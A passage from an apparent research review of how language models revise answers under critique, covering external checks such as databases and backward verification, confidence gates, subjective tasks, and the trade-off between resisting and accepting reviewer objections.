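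This discounting looks beneficial because the majority was always wrong, but the models would probably discount a correct outsider as well, since they had no better reason to doubt the answer than that it came from outsiders. One condition suggests this. When the model's own group was wrong, models followed it in 21.4% of cases if a single outsider gave the right answer, up from 16.7% without the outsider. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects. The simplest precaution is to leave the reviewer's name out of the prompt.

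**Keeping the first answer unless a check supports the change** is the rule with the strongest support from full pipelines. The chemistry program cut the share of wrong molecular formulas from 22% to 4% across four models, using less than a third of the lookups needed to check everything. When the same models reviewed their own work without the database, formulas hardly improved, and on formation energy the models changed 55 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 35 wrong ones. These results come close to confirming Hussain and Nielbo's prediction that a lookup would help where reasoning doesn't, although the experiment did not include a reviewer with a mistaken opinion.

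Nearly all of the improvement came from two open models with many errors to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% wrong to 8%, and GPT-5.5 from 1% to none. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong and did not improve, because it wrote them with subscript characters that the program could not read.

A bad check can also do more damage than a bad reviewer, because the author has been told to obey it. The database held calculated values for the band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity, and these run one to two units below measured values. The program flagged 116 answers, 107 of which were correct measured values. An operator should test any new check on answers already known to be right before letting it overrule the author.

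In mathematics, the check can be another pass over the solution. *BiVerify* (2026) verifies solutions both forward and backward and raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%, repairing 261 answers and ruining 22. Those counts imply that it repaired about 40% of wrong answers and ruined 4% of right ones, so at the same rates it would improve the accuracy of a model that starts below about 91%. Of the 288 wrong answers that became right at some point, 27 ended up wrong again after further passes.

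The model's own confidence is a poor replacement for an outside check. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) trained gates that determine from a first answer whether to reopen it, using 29 open models and three tasks. On yes/no reading questions, revising every answer cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. On questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder 30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1% because it blocked the useful revisions. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the records don't establish that every gate was tested on fresh examples. The results still show why an operator should compare a gate with both never revising and always revising.

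### Tasks without a check

The repairs that pass the test mostly depend on arithmetic, a database or a set of known answers. Overseers most want critiques of work where none of these is available, such as a long research plan, a judgement about whether advice is harmful, or a proof that none of them can follow.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how models revised their answers on an objective task and a subjective one. On the objective task, they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On the subjective task, built from film reviews, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.6, so whether an answer was right had little effect on whether the models revised it. Even on the objective task, self-review lowered four models' accuracy by one to two points, because noticing a doubtful answer is easier than fixing it.

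Some tasks that look uncheckable can be checked with sources outside the model. A model can't derive the date of a treaty, but a search can find it. Other tasks can be broken into parts, some of which are easy to check. For example, a person can quickly confirm an omission identified in a critique of a summary. The danger is that the pipeline then improves the checkable parts without examining the judgement that matters.

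Adding more reviewers of the same kind is unlikely to reduce the remaining damage. In Hu's experiments with group discussions among models, groups that started mostly wrong reached a correct consensus at most 36% of the time. Increasing the group size from six to 24 made no difference, and mixed groups did worse than their best member. Hu estimates that a filter would need a score of about 0.96 to prevent this, well above the best signal's 0.89.

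The operator then has to choose a point between Resistance and Receptivity, and the choice should depend on the stakes. If acting on a wrong answer is dangerous and an expert wrote the draft, it may be right to keep the draft and record the objection. If the author is weak and the reviewer has a good record, accepting most objections makes more sense. If a person has time to look, the pipeline can pass on both the answer and the objection without choosing between them. These suggestions are inferred from the trade-off, and none of the experiments compares these options.

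Locating a model on the line is also hard, because measuring either rate requires knowing which answers are right. An operator can plant errors in good work and see whether the pipeline finds them, but this tests only errors that somebody knew how to write. It is also risky to assume that rates measured on a checkable task will hold on other tasks. Of the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, Yi 1.5 34B was the firmest on both multiple-choice sets, where it adopted the assistants' wrong answer on 1.8% and 10.1% of the questions it had first got right. On SimpleQA, where it had no options to compare and nothing to work out, it did so on 63.0%.
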